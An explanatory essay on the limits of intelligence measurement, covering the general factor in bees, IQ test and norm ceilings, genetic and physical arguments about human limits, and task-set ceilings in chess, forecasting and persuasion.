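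The evidence for a general factor in bees is thin. It comes from three tasks, with about 29 bees in one experiment and 21 in the other. The researchers who ran the experiments thought their samples were too small to reveal such a factor. The first task loaded on the factor at 0.94 in one analysis and 0.997 in the other, so the supposed general factor is almost the same as the score on that task. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues stress that others need to replicate the result.

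Even if the result for bees holds up, it describes only how bees differ from one another and does not place them on a scale with people. The table has roughly the same figure for bees and people, but that does not mean a bee is as intelligent as a person.

To rank species by intelligence, researchers would have to compare them on the same tasks and check that each task tests the same ability in every species. This is difficult because a bee working for sugar water and a chimpanzee working for fruit differ in their senses, bodies and motives as well as in their ability to learn. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, it is not really meaningful to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is more intelligent, because each has the abilities its way of life requires. But researchers can reasonably compare the three on a specific task, such as how fast they learn to open a latch, provided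 that each can reach and move it. A single ranking for all tasks would require evidence that species that do better on one task usually do better on the others, and correlations within each species cannot provide it.

### What an IQ above the human range would mean

People who write about AI sometimes imagine a machine with an IQ of 300 or 1,000. Before asking whether such a machine is possible, we need to distinguish three limits.

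**The test ceiling** is the point where a test has no harder questions left. Everyone who can answer all the questions gets the same score, whether they found the last one hard or trivial. Ruf explains that the ceiling differs from the highest number on the scoring table. The scoring table for Form L-M, the older Stanford-Binet, included very high scores, but an exceptionally gifted child of ten or eleven could run out of questions.

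A deviation IQ is only a rank among people, so the number of people limits how high it can go (the norm ceiling).

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 225 | 8.3 | 1 in 25 quadrillion |

Among the roughly eight billion people alive, one would expect the highest IQ to be about 195. The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet has an extended IQ for unusual cases, which runs from 161 to a theoretical limit of 225. One would expect to find only one person with a score of 225 across three million planets as populous as Earth. Publishers get such figures by extending the normal curve far beyond the people they have tested. A sample of a few thousand people would probably include nobody with an IQ of even 160.

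On this definition, about one person in 10⁴⁰ would have an IQ of 300, but we can't tell from the figure what that person could do. On the ratio definition, a six-year-old who performs like an average eighteen-year-old has an IQ of 300. This compares the child with an ordinary adult, so it doesn't describe a mind above the human range either.

**The ceiling of ability** is the best performance any mind could achieve. This is the limit that matters for forecasts about AI, and IQ norms cannot show it because they only rank people against each other. A machine that solves slightly harder problems than the best person and one that solves vastly harder problems would both rank above everyone. With height, we can measure the world's tallest person in centimetres as well as rank him, so we know how far he is above the second tallest. Intelligence has no equivalent measurement. The change-sensitive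 score could in principle rise above the best human score, but only if someone wrote harder questions and found test-takers who could answer some of them.

### Whether people are near the limit of ability

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated on Aaronson's blog whether the idea of intelligence well beyond the human maximum makes sense. The simplest way to define such intelligence is by speed. A machine that thought exactly like a brilliant physicist but a thousand times faster would do a week's uninterrupted thinking in ten minutes. It would have no new kind of ability, but it would beat every person in any contest with a time limit. Its advantage would shrink in work that requires waiting for experiments or other people.

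There are also physical reasons to doubt that people have reached the limit of intelligence. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, runs on about 20 watts and sends nerve signals at no more than about 120 metres a second. None of these limits applies to a data centre. This does not prove that a bigger or faster system would think better, but it would be a strange coincidence if the best possible mind needed no more space and energy than a skull provides.

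Thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on test scores, and nobody has the favourable version of all of them. The physicist Stephen Hsu estimated that a person who did would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

A simple model gives a figure of this size. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, that each has two equally common versions, and that all have the same effect. Everyone carries two copies of each, or 20,000 in total. On average, 10,000 of these are favourable, just as 20,000 coin tosses give 10,000 heads on average. The standard deviation is √20,000 ÷ 2, or about 71 copies. The highest possible total is 10,000 above average, which is 141 genetic standard deviations. If genes account for half of the variance in test scores, this equals 141 × √0.5, or 100 ordinary standard deviations.

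The best of eight billion people would have only about 450 more favourable copies than the average person. In the model, almost the whole possible range therefore lies beyond anyone who has ever lived.

The calculation's weakness is its assumption that the effects of variants keep adding up in the same way to 100 standard deviations. Researchers estimate those effects from people who mostly lie within three standard deviations of the average, and many relationships that look linear over a short range curve over a longer one. A man 100 standard deviations above average in height would be nearly nine metres tall, and his bones could not support him. A brain with every favourable variant might similarly reach limits on its size, energy supply or stability long before it reached Hsu's figure. The calculation also treats the variants too simply, since real ones differ in effect and some of the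 favourable versions are already common.

The deviation IQ formula would give a score of 1,600 to someone 100 standard deviations above the mean. But nobody could check that score against how rare such people are, and nobody knows what someone with it could do.

Hsu's argument still has some force even if the estimate is far too high. A tenth of it would be ten standard deviations, compared with the 6.3 expected for the highest scorer alive. Breeders have also moved some traits of crops and animals well outside the original population's range by selecting over many generations. Human brains could probably be better than any so far, but it is much less clear by how much.

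### Limits set by the task

People already perform some tasks as well as possible. Any adult can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, and a superhuman mind could do no better against another careful player. How far a mind could surpass people therefore depends on the task.

The highest official chess rating any person has reached is 2882, while the strongest programs are rated around 3600 on lists that compare programs with one another. Taken at face value, the gap is slightly larger than the 700 points between a beginner and an average player, and it gives the program odds of about 60 to 1 against the best human in history. The two sets of ratings are not fully comparable, because the programs on these lists play only one another and their results depend on the hardware and time allowed, but the programs are clearly far ahead. People have played chess and its ancestors for about 1,500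 years without coming near the best possible play.

Chess also shows how a rating can stop rising. Experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. A program that always draws with white scores at least 25 per cent against any opponent, even a perfect one. Under the rating formula, that score puts it at most about 190 points below a perfect player, however much more that player understands. Testers therefore often make programs start from unbalanced positions, where differences in skill still decide games.

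Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chess is unusual because human limitations leave so much room for improvement in few other important tasks. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

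The argument about forecasting is easy to state in numbers. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70 per cent chance, the expected score for a forecast f is

(f − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3

If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. Even perfect judgment improves on the second forecaster's score by only 0.01, because the remaining 0.21 comes from chance.

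However, the 70 per cent depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read every local newspaper and noticed a pattern in the polls might be justified in saying 90 per cent, and the expected score would then be 0.09. The limit on forecasting therefore depends on how much of the future follows from information that exists today but that no person has collected and combined, and nobody knows how much that is.

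Tournament results have not settled whether machines forecast better than the best people. According to The Guardian, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to the public. This put it among the best entrants, but a single season has too few questions to separate skill from luck among the leaders, and models have improved a lot since then.

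The evidence on persuasion counts more clearly against Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A gap of that size should not exist if trained people were close to the limit of persuasion.

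The study does not test their exact prediction, which was about actions that harm a person's own interests. People who give to charity lose money, but they may be glad they gave. Persuasion also has an upper limit, because a speaker can at most convince everyone. If professional canvassers got donations from 30 per cent of the people they approached, even an unlimited intelligence could get them from only 3.3 times as many.
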